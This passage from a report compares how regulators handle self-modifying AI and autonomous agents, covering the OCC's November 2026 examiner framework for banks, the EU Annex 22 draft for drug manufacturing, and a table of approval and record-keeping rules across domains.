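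The OCC then published a framework on 4 November 2026 to help its own examiners address agents, and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for what it used to call AI, and does not imply a system that surpasses people. The framework adds no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework ties the strength of controls to what happens if a system fails. Examiners may look at how serious a decision is, whether it can be reversed, how much the system may do alone and whether its output can be explained. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may therefore be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This partly closes the gap left by the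 April definition, since examiners may again scrutinize fixed-rule systems that can move money.

The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions fall into the critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting into the high tier below it. The lender's agent would be in the critical tier if it refused applicants by itself, but might be only in the high tier if a loan officer made each decision with its help. The tiers have no fixed list of controls, so the bank and its examiner have to decide what the difference between tiers means in practice.

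Three parts of the framework bear directly on self-modification. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that a single validation may not be enough when prompts, model updates or a supplier's modifications change a system's behaviour. The OCC treats human oversight as effective only if reviewers have enough time, information and authority to refuse. An officer who has to approve 240 edits in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each, which is unlikely to be enough. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, banks should also consider keeping records that allow important actions to be reconstructed, and procedures for suspending a system or reversing the harm.

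The framework also covers remedies for customers after an error. A bank may need to find everyone affected, assess the harm to each person and have someone independently verify that the work is complete. The lender could find the affected applicants by the version name it stores with each decision.

The framework applies to banks that the OCC supervises. State examiners have their own methods. PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* warns that they may ask for records of recent platform changes even from a company that says it uses no AI, because a supplier may have added AI in a routine update.

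### Is exclusion a good idea?

Excluding self-modifying models makes inspection easier, because an inspector can check that a model has not changed by comparing two digests. Checking that a model changes safely requires examining the edits, the gate, the test data and the evaluator, and few inspectors have experience with any of these. Most of the evidence on self-modifying systems also comes from simulations and benchmarks, which is weak support for using one to release injectable drugs.

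A vial-inspection model that kept learning in use would also get one-sided feedback, like Akhtyamov's ungated credit screen. People re-examine rejected vials but rarely open accepted ones, so the model would tend to reject fewer vials over time. Keeping the model frozen until someone has tested the new version on vials whose contents are known prevents that drift.

A frozen model cannot adapt when conditions change, so it may make more errors until it is replaced. Suppose vials from a new supplier raise the share of defective vials the model misses from 2% to 6%. With 50 defective vials a day and 30 days to retrain, test and release a new model, 60 more defective vials would get through. The factory can return to human inspection in the meantime instead. The case for letting a model adapt in use is stronger where no such fallback exists or where conditions change faster than people can approve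 releases.

The objection to excluding a whole technology is that risk depends on how it is used. A language model that sorts complaint letters into five categories, with fixed instructions and a person who reads every letter, may be easier to control than an image model that rejects vials on its own. Exclusion can also push work into categories with weaker rules. If a factory labels its use of a language model "non-critical", the draft's requirements for independent test data become optional, so the factory has an incentive to choose that label. In banking, the April exclusion left agents without the guidance that ordinary scoring formulas have.

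Annex 22 may already contain a better test than its ban on language models. The factory must describe all the inputs the model will receive, including rare variations, and collect enough test cases for every relevant subgroup. Nobody can do this for an agent that accepts any text and chooses among dozens of tools, so such an agent would fail even without the ban. A frozen model with a narrow use, such as reading an expiry date from a printed label, might pass.

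It would not justify letting a model change itself in critical use without a new release. EMA did not assume an answer to that in any of its questions to its experts, and the consultation replies show that manufacturers are interested in the technology but do not show that its controls work. For now, it is safer for an agent to propose a change and for people to release it as a tested version. The main drawback is delay, which a factory, airline or bank can measure before it asks for more freedom.

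### The domains compared

| Domain | What may change | Who approves | What the record contains | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Changes listed in an authorised plan | The FDA approves the plan; the manufacturer releases each change | Each change and its test results | Statute in force; FDA guidance on plans is nonbinding |
| EU high-risk AI, such as credit scoring | Changes planned in the first conformity assessment | The provider itself for credit scoring; an outside body for some products | Technical documentation and automatic event logs | Law in force; main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
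| EU drug manufacturing, critical uses | Nothing during use; new versions through change control | The manufacturer, subject to inspection | Tests, access to test data, every change and any reason for not retesting | Draft; final text planned for early 2027 |
| US banks, statistical models | Whatever the bank's own policy allows | The bank | A model inventory and documentation | Guidance without enforceable standards |
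| US banks, generative AI and agents | No specific limits | The bank | Examiners may look for evidence of actions and system changes | Outside the April 2026 guidance; OCC examiner framework since November 2026; general law applies |
| Aviation | Nothing after approval, under the European concept paper of 2024; new versions need approval | The aviation authority or a design organisation it has authorised | The approved configuration and the evidence for it | No settled route for learning in operation |
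| Industrial safety systems | Planned modifications; dynamic reconfiguration not recommended at levels 2 to 4 | The people responsible for the safety system, with independent assessment | The request, the analysis of effects and the new tests | IEC 61508 is a standard that laws or contracts may invoke; the December 2025 guidance is advice |
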